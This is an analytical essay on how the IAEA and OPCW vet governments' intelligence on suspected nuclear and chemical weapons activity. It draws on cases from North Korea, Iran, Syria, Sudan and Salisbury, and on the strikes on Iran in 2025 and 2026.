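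Suppose a government has satellite photographs of lorries delivering drums to a workshop in another country, and an informant who says the drums contain uranium. Its officials might describe the evidence to a few senior IAEA staff in person and leave copies. The staff lock these in a safe, and only a few named people can see them. The government will probably have degraded the photographs first to hide how good its satellites are. Hibbs points out that this makes the photographs harder to authenticate. The IAEA also can't usually question another country's informant, whereas if it doubts a figure in a public database, it can ask the people who run the database where they got it.

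IAEA analysts compare the tip with the state's declarations, earlier inspection results, trade records, commercial satellite images and tips from other governments. Yukiya Amano, who led the IAEA from 2009 to 2019, said in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano* (2018) that the agency "does not take any information at face value" and that it reviews what third parties provide together with everything else it knows.

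If the tip still looks credible, the IAEA asks the accused state to explain. The question can expose the source, because a state asked about drums in a particular workshop will wonder who saw them. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the IAEA asks to visit. Inspectors wipe walls and equipment with cotton cloths, and laboratories that don't know which site each cloth came from search it for uranium particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The mix of isotopes, which are lighter and heavier forms of the same element, shows whether anyone has enriched the uranium.

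The director general reports the results to the 35-member Board of Governors. The Board decides whether the state has broken its agreement, and if it finds a breach, the statute requires it to tell the Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them.

The Board's members are governments, and they don't treat every failure alike. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Board found Syria in breach in 2011 and referred it to the Council, but did not refer Egypt's "repeated failures" to report nuclear material and facilities in 2005. Goldschmidt, in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, asked why neither Egypt nor South Korea, which had reporting failures in 2004, was referred. He had run the IAEA's inspections department, so his complaint that the Board had never settled what counts as a breach deserves some weight.

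### Where the accused state can refuse

| The IAEA's request | What the state can do | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | Deny, delay or call the evidence forged | The director general tells the Board that the question is open |
| A visit to an undeclared place under the Additional Protocol | Dispute the reasons, or offer another way to settle the question | The Board calls on the state to cooperate |
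| A special inspection | Refuse | The Board can declare access urgent and go to the Security Council |
| Compliance after referral | Ignore the Council or leave the treaty | Sanctions, if no permanent member objects |

Routine IAEA inspections cover only places that the state has declared. To go elsewhere, inspectors need one of two further powers. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement introduced in 1997, lets them ask to take samples at almost any location, often with 24 hours' notice. A state that says it can't admit them must make every reasonable effort to help in another way, such as letting them take samples next door. The older power is the special inspection, which the IAEA can request under an ordinary safeguards agreement when a state's explanations are inadequate.

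The IAEA has rarely used special inspections. It requested one in North Korea in 1993, after laboratory results contradicted the country's account of how much plutonium it had made. The United States supplied satellite photographs of two places that seemed to hold hidden nuclear waste, and Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, had them shown to the Board in a closed session. North Korea refused the inspection and announced that it was leaving the treaty. The Board referred the case to the Security Council, which only called on North Korea to reconsider. The photographs had persuaded the Board, but the inspectors could not sample the waste. In 2009 the Carnegie Endowment's *IAEA Must Reassert its Authority to Save the Nonproliferation Regime* urged the IAEA to revive its right to special inspections at undeclared facilities.

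A state can also delay until there is little left to find. In early 2012 the IAEA asked to see a building at Parchin, an Iranian military site where, according to other governments, Iran had installed a chamber for testing explosives. Iran did not allow a proper visit until September 2015. Satellite images taken in the meantime showed demolition and earth-moving around the building. Iranian staff then took samples while the IAEA monitored them, and laboratories found two particles of apparently processed uranium, too few to support a conclusion.

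Refusing inspectors access doesn't prove guilt, since a military base may contain secrets unrelated to uranium. But it leaves the IAEA with a tip it can neither confirm nor reject, and the accuser and the accused will both claim that the lack of a result supports them.

### The disclosure dilemma

Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) uses the term "disclosure dilemma" for the choice between exposing a violation and protecting the source. The dilemma arises only if a government has both something to gain and something to lose by disclosing. A government has no reason to expose an ally or to hide a fact that it can reveal without loss.

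Carnegie and Carson give an example from Bosnia. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, Serbian leaders learned that they were being watched, and their forces went back to dig up the graves and scatter the evidence. The release of the Cuban photographs in 1962 also helped an adversary learn about American intelligence. In a draft of their book, Carnegie and Carson quote a CIA memo from March 1963 whose author complained that American intelligence had been "goaded into revealing so much about its workings" and feared that the Soviet Union would know exactly which mistakes to avoid next time.

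Governments have two obvious ways round the dilemma, and neither works well. They can remove the sensitive details, but then outsiders see an interested party making a claim without evidence. Or they can show everything to close allies, who may not be the countries they need to convince. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need Ghana's and Estonia's votes on the IAEA's Board.

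The third way is an international organisation that can keep secrets, which Carnegie and Carson compare to a bank vault. Besides good security, it needs a reputation for neutrality, because most governments will have to accept its judgement without seeing the intelligence behind it.

An organisation's security doesn't have to be perfect. An official at one international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few governments to be able to break into some of its systems. They used the systems anyway, because everyone else was still shut out. Under the earlier rule for releasing intelligence, an organisation only has to lower the chance of losing the source (q) enough for the gain to outweigh the harm.

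### What the 2019 study found

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson compared the intelligence that governments gave the IAEA before and after it strengthened its protection of secrets in the early 1990s. They also examined every case of a country suspected of seeking nuclear weapons. They found that after the reforms, governments shared more intelligence and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

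The first finding is easier to accept than the second. Governments presumably share more with an organisation they trust more, and the North Korean photographs are an early example. The second finding credits the IAEA with the fall in suspected facilities, which assumes that governments closed or avoided building them because inspectors had better information. Many other developments in the early 1990s could explain the fall.

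The list of cases in the book shows how little there is to compare. It covers 14 countries.

| Period the case covers | Countries |
|---|---|
| Ends by 1991 | Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, India, Iraq, South Africa, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Continues beyond 1991 | Iran, Israel, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan |
| Begins after 1991 | Syria |

There is evidence from only six countries of what happened after the reforms, and two of them, Israel and Pakistan, never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. At almost the same time as the reforms, the Cold War ended, South Africa dismantled its bombs, and Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry. Carnegie and Carson discuss the end of the Cold War as an alternative explanation in the book, but with so few cases, no statistical method can fully separate its effect from that of the reforms, so the direction of their result matters more than its exact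 size.

The surviving documents may also distort the count of how much intelligence each government shared. Carnegie and Carson's study, *Replication Data for*, used files from the IAEA, the CIA's reading room, the US National Archives and two research archives in Washington. These files probably record American tips better than French or Israeli ones. They should also be more complete for the 1970s than for recent years, because governments have had less time to declassify recent files. If so, the real increase in sharing could be larger than Carnegie and Carson measured.

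### Iran's weapons documents

In mid-2005 American officials showed IAEA leaders a set of documents that had reportedly come out of Iran on a laptop. The IAEA later counted more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides and engineering drawings, along with some videos. They described work on converting uranium, testing explosives and redesigning the nose of a missile, apparently to carry a nuclear warhead. The public learned of the documents from newspapers that November and, from 2008, from summaries in the IAEA's reports.

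Iran was told what many of the documents contained but could not always keep copies. The IAEA wrote in 2008 that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and was not permitted to pass copies on. This seriously weakened its test of the documents, because Iranians were best able to spot a wrong name or an impossible date. They also had the strongest motive to invent mistakes, but inspectors can check whether a claimed mistake is real.

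Iran replied in May 2008 with a 117-page document. It accepted that some of the names and organisations were real but called the documents forgeries, arguing that electronic files are easy to fake and that these lacked the expected seals and secrecy markings. The drawings also show an old nose cone, which the American journalist Gareth Porter later said Iran had already decided to replace when the work supposedly took place. That is a good reason for suspicion, but an engineering team in a secret programme could have been working from an outdated design.

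The IAEA couldn't establish authenticity from the files alone, so it looked for connections to things it could check. One document was an Iranian company's letter, with handwritten notes about the missile project. Iran produced its own copy of the letter without the notes. This showed that the letter was real and tied the file to Iran, but a forger could have added the notes to a stolen letter.

By November 2011 the IAEA had received information from more than ten governments. It had also done its own research and interviewed members of the smuggling network that had supplied Iran. It judged the information "overall, credible" because the sources agreed on the technical content, the people involved and the dates.

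The strength of that agreement depends on whether the sources were independent. If ten governments each supplied an independent report with a likelihood ratio of 2, the combined ratio would be 2^10, or 1,024. If all ten had passed on versions of the same laptop files, the combined ratio would still be 2. The true figure must lie between the two, but the IAEA would have struggled to estimate it because governments that share intelligence rarely explain where it came from. The interviews and the IAEA's own research were valuable partly because no intelligence service had chosen them.

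A year later someone leaked another document to the Associated Press, a graph with calculations of a nuclear explosion's yield. Hibbs thought the IAEA had probably seen the graph already and had argued internally about whether it was genuine. He thought too little was known about the graph for it to add to the case against Iran. The physicists Yousaf Butt and Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress soon pointed out that its figures for energy and power disagreed by a factor of nearly a million. The error made the graph poor evidence of a competent weapons programme, though it doesn't prove forgery, since scientists do mix up units.

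According to the Associated Press, the leak came from officials of a country critical of Iran's programme. If so, a government disclosed the secret, not the IAEA. The confidentiality protections that Carnegie and Carson describe protect a government that shares intelligence against leaks by careless IAEA officials, but they can't stop that government from publishing the intelligence itself when that becomes convenient.

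In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some work had continued afterwards. It found no credible signs of such work after 2009. Iran never accepted the IAEA's conclusion, but the agency's Board then closed the file, which cleared the way for that year's nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers to take effect.

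### The archive and the warehouse

On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took part of an archive on Iran's nuclear weapons work. They took 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on 183 compact discs, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American research group that opposed the nuclear deal (FDD, 2019). Three months later Benjamin Netanyahu displayed the binders and discs on television.

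FDD reports that American and British intelligence officials considered the files genuine. It also argues that the files refute the 2007 American judgement that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, because they show that the programme continued in a smaller, more scattered form. The IAEA had said something similar in 2015. The archive was more useful to inspectors for identifying facilities, equipment and activities they had not known about. Iran called the material fabricated, and its foreign minister also dismissed it as a rehash of old allegations.

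| Material | What the public saw | What inspectors had |
|---|---|---|
| Documents from 2005 | Press accounts and IAEA summaries | Over 1,000 pages, many in electronic form |
| Graph leaked in 2012 | The graph | Probably the graph, before the leak |
| Archive, 2018 | A televised presentation and selected pages | Copies of documents from Israel |
| Turquzabad, 2018 | A photograph and a location | The tip and, later, their own samples |

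That September, Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran had kept nuclear equipment and material in a second warehouse, in Tehran's Turquzabad district, and had recently removed 15 kilograms of radioactive material from it. Five days later, Amano issued the statement about not taking information at face value. VOA noted that it was his first since the speech and did not mention Israel. The Israeli Prime Minister's Office replied the same day in *PMO on the IAEA Statement 2 October 2018* (2018), which told the IAEA to send inspectors with Geiger counters immediately and predicted that they would prove Netanyahu right.

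Inspectors first took samples at Turquzabad in February 2019, more than four months after the speech, which gave Iran time to clean the site. Satellite images showed that shipping containers had disappeared from the yard during 2018. The cleaning left traces, and in November 2019 the IAEA reported finding particles of processed natural uranium at an undeclared location in Iran, which it did not name. Further analysis found particles whose mix of isotopes had been altered, including some low-enriched uranium. A Geiger counter might well have missed such small traces, and it could not have measured their isotopes.

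The samples supported the central part of Netanyahu's claim, that the warehouse had held undeclared nuclear material or equipment contaminated with it. They could not confirm the figure of 15 kilograms. A few particles also don't show that anyone was building a weapon there in 2018, because equipment from a programme that ended years earlier could have left the same traces.

Iran's explanations did not satisfy the IAEA, and Iran later suggested that a third party might have contaminated its sites deliberately. Israel had shown that it could get agents into a Tehran warehouse, so the suggestion wasn't absurd, but it became harder to believe as inspectors found uranium elsewhere. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two more sites. Iran refused for about seven months, saying the requests relied on fabricated material from intelligence services. In June the Board voted 25 to 2 to call on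 Iran to cooperate. Iran then let the inspectors in, and they found processed uranium at both sites. A saboteur would have had to plant traces at three sites and either guess that inspectors would choose them or arrange for the intelligence tips to point there.

Uranium particles on a sampling cloth are better evidence than another document, because an intelligence service can forge a convincing letter much more easily than it can plant the right particles in a foreign building. The inspectors used the tip to decide where to look, but their conclusion didn't depend on trusting it. The Board found Iran in breach of its obligations only in June 2025, nearly seven years after Netanyahu's speech.

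### Who directs the inspectors' attention?

By passing on tips about its rivals and keeping quiet about its friends, a government can influence the IAEA without lying. Carnegie and Carson accept this objection to their solution and describe states turning the flow of information on and off "to shape who and what gets scrutinized". According to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of their book, the United States has shared the most intelligence with the IAEA, which has led to closer scrutiny of countries such as Iran and less scrutiny of American allies such as Pakistan.

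Pakistan is a weak example, though, because it never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA can inspect only the facilities Pakistan has agreed to open, so an American tip about a secret bomb factory would have given inspectors no right to enter it. The same is true of Israel. A fairer comparison would be an American ally inside the treaty, but the book lists none after 1991. The objection is still plausible, because governments have no reason to incriminate their friends and outsiders cannot see what they withhold.

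The selection problem in the earlier example, where a government publishes three reports out of ten, also affects which countries get reported to inspectors. Even if inspectors test every tip honestly and reject every false one, their list of proven violators can mislead when the tips concern only one side's rivals. Careful vetting protects innocent states from false accusations but does not identify guilty states that nobody reports.

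Russia and Iran have made a broader complaint. Around 2012 the IAEA was extending its State-level concept, under which it plans inspections around everything it knows about a country instead of following the same routine at each facility. It had called an earlier stage "information-driven" safeguards. According to Hibbs, Russian diplomats called them "intelligence-driven" and worried that bad information could give the United States cover to interfere in countries friendly to Russia. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, claimed the real aim was to enter "the national security domain of member states".

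The argument was fiercest in September 2013, when the Board discussed a report on the concept. Rockwood, a lawyer who had worked for the IAEA for decades, called the reaction "decidedly vitriolic". In the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, she traces the approach to methods the secretariat had presented to the Board in 2002 without a similar dispute. The secretariat responded to members' questions with *Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2014), which placed the concept within the IAEA's existing legal powers.

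Both critics had interests of their own. Iran was under investigation, and Hibbs reports that Russia had disliked the IAEA's handling of information about a former Soviet weapons scientist who had worked in Iran. But their complaint could be valid whatever their motives. The United States supplies the most intelligence to the IAEA and is also the largest contributor to its regular budget, paying about a quarter of it according to FDD (2021).

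The IAEA would depend less on governments if it could collect its own secret intelligence, but Carnegie and Carson think states would never agree, because the IAEA could then spy on them too. It can still buy satellite images, take samples and publicly reject bad tips. Mohamed ElBaradei's exposure of the Niger forgeries in 2003 is still the best proof that it can contradict the government that supplies most of its intelligence. Hibbs argues that the IAEA's credibility in such cases ultimately rests on the director general. That is a heavy responsibility for one official, since governments elect the director general and can decline to re-elect them.

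### Salisbury and the two-part report

Inspectors can give the public and governments different amounts of detail, as they did in one chemical weapons case. On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the Soviet Union had developed. Theresa May, the prime minister, said it was highly likely that Russia was responsible, but Russia denied it.

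Britain invited the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to check its scientists' work, so the inspectors needed no permission from the accused state. They took blood from the two Skripals and a police officer who had also fallen ill, collected samples around the city, and took portions of samples the British already held. They then sent everything to independent laboratories in the OPCW's network.

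On 12 April, at Britain's request, the OPCW published a short summary and sent a full confidential report to its member states, including Russia.

| Question | Public summary | Confidential report |
|---|---|---|
| Did the laboratories confirm Britain's identification? | Yes | Yes |
| How pure was the chemical? | Very pure | Very pure |
| What was it called, and what was its structure? | Withheld | Given |
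| Who made or used it? | Not addressed | Not addressed |

Carnegie and Carson describe a version of this method in which only a few staff see the confidential report. The OPCW shared its confidential report with over 190 governments, so the accused government could examine the evidence and have its own chemists respond. Withholding the formula from the public was sensible but probably achieved little, because a former Soviet chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, had published Novichok structures in a book ten years earlier.

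The inspectors confirmed only what their samples could show. High purity suggests a skilled laboratory but doesn't identify the country. Britain based its accusation against Russia on intelligence that the OPCW had not tested. The day after the report, Mark Sedwill, the national security adviser, published a letter to NATO's secretary general saying that Russia had produced and stored small quantities of Novichoks within the previous decade, and had studied door handles as a way of delivering nerve agents. In March, before the inspectors reported, more than 20 countries had expelled over 100 Russian officials after private briefings from Britain.

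Russia then made its own selective release. On 14 April its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating drug that he linked to Western arsenals. Four days later the OPCW's director general, Ahmet Üzümcü, explained that the traces came from a control sample. The OPCW had added a chemical related to BZ to test the laboratories' work. Newspaper readers had to decide which man to believe without the confidential report, which governments could compare with Üzümcü's explanation.

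## When military action comes before inspection is finished

There had been no military strike in Salisbury, so inspectors could collect samples within weeks, and Britain and Russia could argue over the results. In three other disputes, the attack came first. American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998, and Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert in 2007. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026.

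| Question | Al-Shifa, Sudan | Al Kibar, Syria | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the accusers publish? | A description of a soil sample, four days later | Photographs and a video, seven months later | General claims, with little evidence of weapons work |
| What did inspectors know beforehand? | Nothing | Nothing | A lot about declared sites, less about others |
| Could they go in afterwards? | Sudan wanted an inquiry, the United States did not | Once in 2008, then hardly at all until 2024 | Not to the bombed sites |
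| What have they established since? | Nothing, as there was no official inquiry | The building was a reactor | Very little |

### A soil sample from Khartoum

On 7 August 1998, bombs at the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania killed more than 200 people. The United States blamed Osama bin Laden, and on 20 August it fired cruise missiles at training camps in Afghanistan and at the Al-Shifa plant in Khartoum, Sudan. An American official quoted by The Independent had "high confidence" that the plant produced a chemical used only to make the nerve agent VX. He said his government had seen no commercial products from the plant and that Sudanese soldiers patrolled it.

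Four days after the strike, while Sudan was demanding proof, a senior intelligence official disclosed that a secret agent had obtained soil samples, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998). The soil reportedly contained EMPTA, a chemical that can be turned into VX. Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, reported that the agent had supposedly collected the sample two months before the attack and that a laboratory had analysed it a month later. Officials released little else. Accounts differ on where the soil came from. The Mail & Guardian places it in the grounds of the complex, while the World Socialist Web Site (1999), a partisan source, places it outside the factory. Soil from outside the grounds would be weaker evidence, because someone else could have spilled the chemical there.

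American officials claimed that EMPTA had no legitimate commercial use. The OPCW contradicted them, according to a New York Times report relayed by the World Socialist Web Site (1998). Other chemists wondered whether the laboratory had picked up pesticide residue. The Independent describes the laboratory as reputable and independent, which makes a mistake less likely but does not explain how the chemical got into the soil.

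Reporters reached the ruins within hours and soon disproved part of the official account. Al-Shifa was one of Sudan's main producers of medicine, and it had a UN-approved contract to sell veterinary drugs to Iraq. Salah Idris, a businessman, had bought the plant that March, apparently without American intelligence noticing. An agency that didn't know who owned the plant or what it sold probably knew less about it than "high confidence" suggested, though none of this rules out secret chemical work.

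Sudan had not yet joined the chemical weapons treaty, so the OPCW had no right to inspect the plant, but Sudan itself asked the Security Council to investigate. The United States said an investigation was unnecessary because its intelligence had already proved the case. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States also refused to let an independent laboratory analyse the soil. The government had good reason to protect the intercepted communications that supported part of its case. It had much less reason to withhold the soil, since officials had already revealed that an agent collected it, and a second laboratory would not have needed to know who the agent was.

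Lawyers for the plant's owner, Idris, commissioned the only thorough tests. They hired Thomas Tullius, a chemist at Boston University, who had samples taken from 13 places, including an intact septic tank that collected chemicals from the whole plant. Several laboratories found neither EMPTA nor the substance it breaks down into. If the plant had made EMPTA and each place had only a 20% chance of retaining a trace, the chance of finding nothing in all 13 places would be about 5% (0.8^13). This assumes that the samples were independent and that the fire and the following weeks hadn't removed the traces. Tullius was working for an interested party, but the American government could have tested the same ground and chose not to.

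The United States had also frozen Idris's money. He sued, and in May 1999 the government released about $24 million rather than defend the freeze in court, much as the Pentagon later backed down over Xiaomi. That August, Sudan's UN mission sent the Security Council a Washington Post article headlined "U.S. wasn't sure plant had nerve gas role" (*Letter dated 23 August 1999 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan*, 1999). The official American inquiry into the 11 September 2001 attacks noted that the officials responsible still defended the strike, but that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

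### The reactor at Al Kibar

Israel bombed a large square building at Al Kibar, in Syria's Deir el-Zour province, on 6 September 2007, and did not publicly admit it until 2018. Syria said it was an ordinary military building. Syria cleared the ruins within weeks and later put up a new building in the same place.

American officials published the evidence on 24 April 2008, in a briefing that included a video and photographs taken inside the building during construction. The building in the photographs closely resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which makes plutonium for weapons. The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor. They had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel and no work on a warhead. Publishing both confidence levels was unusually candid. President Bush later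 wrote that he had declined to order an American strike on the site because his agencies could not confirm a weapons programme.

The officials said they had kept quiet for seven months because publicity might have pushed Syria into retaliating against Israel. ElBaradei, who still led the IAEA, complained the next day that nobody had given the agency the information in time to check it. He also criticised Israel for using force before inspectors could establish the facts. Syria had a safeguards agreement, so the IAEA could have questioned Syria about the building before Israel destroyed it.

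Davenport (2026) writes in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* that Syria refused the IAEA's first request to inspect the site in 2008. It let inspectors visit once, that June, and they found particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria suggested that the particles came from Israeli bombs, but the IAEA thought this unlikely given the particles' composition. Syria then refused a second visit and access to three other places that seemed connected with the site.

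In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Amano told the Board that Syria had had ample time to cooperate but had not, according to Arab News' *What the IAEA’s latest findings reveal about Assad’s secret nuclear program* (2026). The Board found Syria in breach and referred it to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against the referral, and the Council took no action.

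The inspectors made no further progress until 2024, the last year of Bashar al-Assad's rule, when they took samples at the three related places. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports a significant number of uranium particles at one of them. According to Newsday, some of the particles were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step in making fuel.

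Rebels overthrew Assad that December, and the new government gave the IAEA unrestricted access. In July 2026 it told the agency it had discovered a store of nuclear material. American officials told Axios that this was yellowcake, a refined ore, but inspectors who examined it found about 73 tonnes of uranium metal. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*, 55 tonnes of it was fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste. The difference matters because finished fuel rods are made for a reactor, whereas yellowcake has many possible uses. The rods amount to roughly one full load for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon.

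Excavation at Al Kibar also uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) describes the confidential IAEA report of 1 September, which links one related site to making fuel and another to "planned reprocessing activities". Reprocessing extracts plutonium, so this partly fills the gap that American officials had admitted in 2008. The IAEA formally concluded only that Syria had failed to report nuclear material, facilities and activities.

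### Iran, June 2025

Iran differs from the other two cases because inspectors had worked there for decades. In November 2024 the Board asked for a full assessment of whether Iran had undeclared nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The IAEA delivered it on 31 May 2025. It concluded that three sites had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). Iran had then kept material or contaminated equipment from the programme at Turquzabad, the warehouse in Netanyahu's speech, from 2009 to 2018. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) says the IAEA had never before connected all four sites.

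Iran replied that its security services had found further signs of sabotage at the sites. It also said that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not ban it from enriching uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons, and that the IAEA was monitoring this work. The IAEA was indeed monitoring it. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of 60% uranium that the IAEA estimates Iran had on 13 June. They knew far more about this material, which most worried other governments, than about the old programme.

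On 12 June the IAEA Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance, and that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. It did not find that Iran was building a weapon. The Board needed another resolution to report the non-compliance to the Security Council.

Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June. Israel attacked Iran that morning and the IAEA cancelled the visit. Seventeen months later the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it had held any nuclear material, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

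Netanyahu said Iran had recently taken steps to turn its enriched uranium into weapons, but Israel published no evidence that outsiders could test. In March, the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told the Senate that her agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. She also said its stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. Days after the attack, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Israel might have learned something after March, but President Trump gave no new evidence when he said Gabbard was wrong. American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

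The Board's finding also gave Israel no legal permission to attack. The Board had judged only whether the state had broken its safeguards agreement, and a state can do that without being about to attack anyone.

### The case for war in 2026

American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February 2026, and Grossi attended to advise on inspections. They had planned technical talks for the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked. In a video that day, Trump said Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme and was developing missiles that could soon reach the United States. Davenport (2026) notes in *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* that Trump presented no evidence of a weapons effort or of specific steps to rebuild.

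| Public claim | Intelligence or inspection findings |
|---|---|
| Iran tried to rebuild its nuclear programme (Trump) | Clean-up at bombed sites and work at others, but no sign of renewed enrichment |
| Iran was "probably a week away" from material for a bomb (Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy) | Four to eight months |
| Iran's missiles could soon reach the United States (Trump) | Possible by 2035, if Iran decided to build them |
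| Iran planned to strike first (Pete Hegseth, defence secretary) | No sign of preparations for a first strike |

Witkoff's figure seems to have been out of date. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House offers shifting rationales for war with Iran*, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated before the strikes of June 2025 that Iran could enrich enough uranium for a first device in "probably less than one week". People familiar with later assessments said the strikes had lengthened this to between four and eight months. Trump was also still claiming that those strikes had "obliterated" the sites, which would be hard to reconcile with an estimate of only a week.

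Sherman (2026) compared Trump's missile claim with a public DIA assessment from May 2025, which estimated that Iran could have a long-range missile by 2035 if it chose to pursue one. The claim about a first strike had less support. Kellman and Amiri (2026), in *Former Trump official on White House’s ‘challenge’ with standard practice*, report that administration officials privately told congressional staff that intelligence did not suggest Iran was preparing a first strike.

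Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, gave a different reason. He said Israel was going to attack anyway, and Iran would then have retaliated against American forces. If so, the threat was real but depended on an attack that the United States had spent weeks helping Israel plan. The next day, Trump denied that Israel had forced him to act. The White House spoke of "the president's feeling, based on fact" that Iran posed an imminent threat.

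The United States had some cause for concern. A former American intelligence official told reporters before the attack that the agencies were worried about how fast Iran was rebuilding its missile forces. An official on a press call on 28 February described nuclear weapons as Iran's ultimate ambition and conventional missiles as the short-term threat. That may be an honest account of why the United States attacked, but it contradicts the suggestion that a bomb was weeks away.

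### How much "we don't see" is worth

Grossi said on 2 March that "we don't see a structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons". He also told CNN that Iran had not been days or weeks from a bomb. Critics of the war have often quoted him, including in the Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026).

His statement is evidence against the American case, but weaker evidence than it would have been a year earlier. By March, inspectors had been unable to enter the bombed plants for more than eight months, and much of what they knew came from satellite images. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that Iran has a secret weapons programme, and assumes that inspectors would never report one that didn't exist. If inspectors with full access would notice a real programme 90% of the time, a report that they see nothing lowers her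 estimate to 9%. If they would notice it only 30% of the time because they can't get in, the same report lowers her estimate to 41%.

Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in tunnels at Isfahan. On 6 February the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance, and it asked to visit. The Arms Control Association saw no evidence that Iran was trying to recover the uranium, and the vehicles could have belonged to guards or repair crews. An inspector could have settled this by counting the containers. Iran replied the same day that the tunnels had come under illegal attack, and the visit did not take place.

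### Access since the attacks

According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency withdrew all its inspectors from Iran for safety by the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Inspectors returned for a time, and by November they had visited many of the facilities that the bombing had not hit (IAEA, 2025). Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution demanding information about the country's uranium.

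The attacks of February 2026 stopped inspections again. Since then, inspectors are known to have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The IAEA cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has now, or where it is. It estimates that on the day Israel first attacked, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site.

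That resolution, passed on 9 September 2026, reported Iran's breach to the Security Council, a step the Board had left open in June 2025. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia and China against, so the Council is unlikely to act. The Board had last reported Iran to the Council in 2006, and it reported this breach only after the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran twice.

Iran blames the attackers for the lack of inspections. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026), its ambassador argued that the war had made safe access "materially impossible" and that the IAEA had itself stopped work first. He cited the rules of treaty law that excuse a state when events prevent it from performing an obligation. The argument has some force while bombs are falling, but it doesn't explain why, three months before the second war, Iran ended an agreement that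 was working at undamaged sites. His claim that Iran had never suspended its obligations is also hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025, even if Iran distinguishes between its obligations and its cooperation.

Grossi asked for immediate access when he addressed the Security Council in October 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). A month later the IAEA asked for "incremental steps" in a report, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that Iran's deputy foreign minister had ruled out visits to damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume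 at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). They cited Grossi's view that no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning. Two days of access in June 2025 might have answered questions about the Isfahan plant that remain open after seventeen months of diplomacy.

### Does waiting let a programme escape?

Governments that strike early argue that inspectors are slow, that the accused state can obstruct them, and that the programme may meanwhile finish its work or move. Opponents argue that an attack destroys the evidence and gives the accused state a reason to shut inspectors out. Which argument should prevail depends on how sure the government is of its accusation and how easily the programme could be moved.

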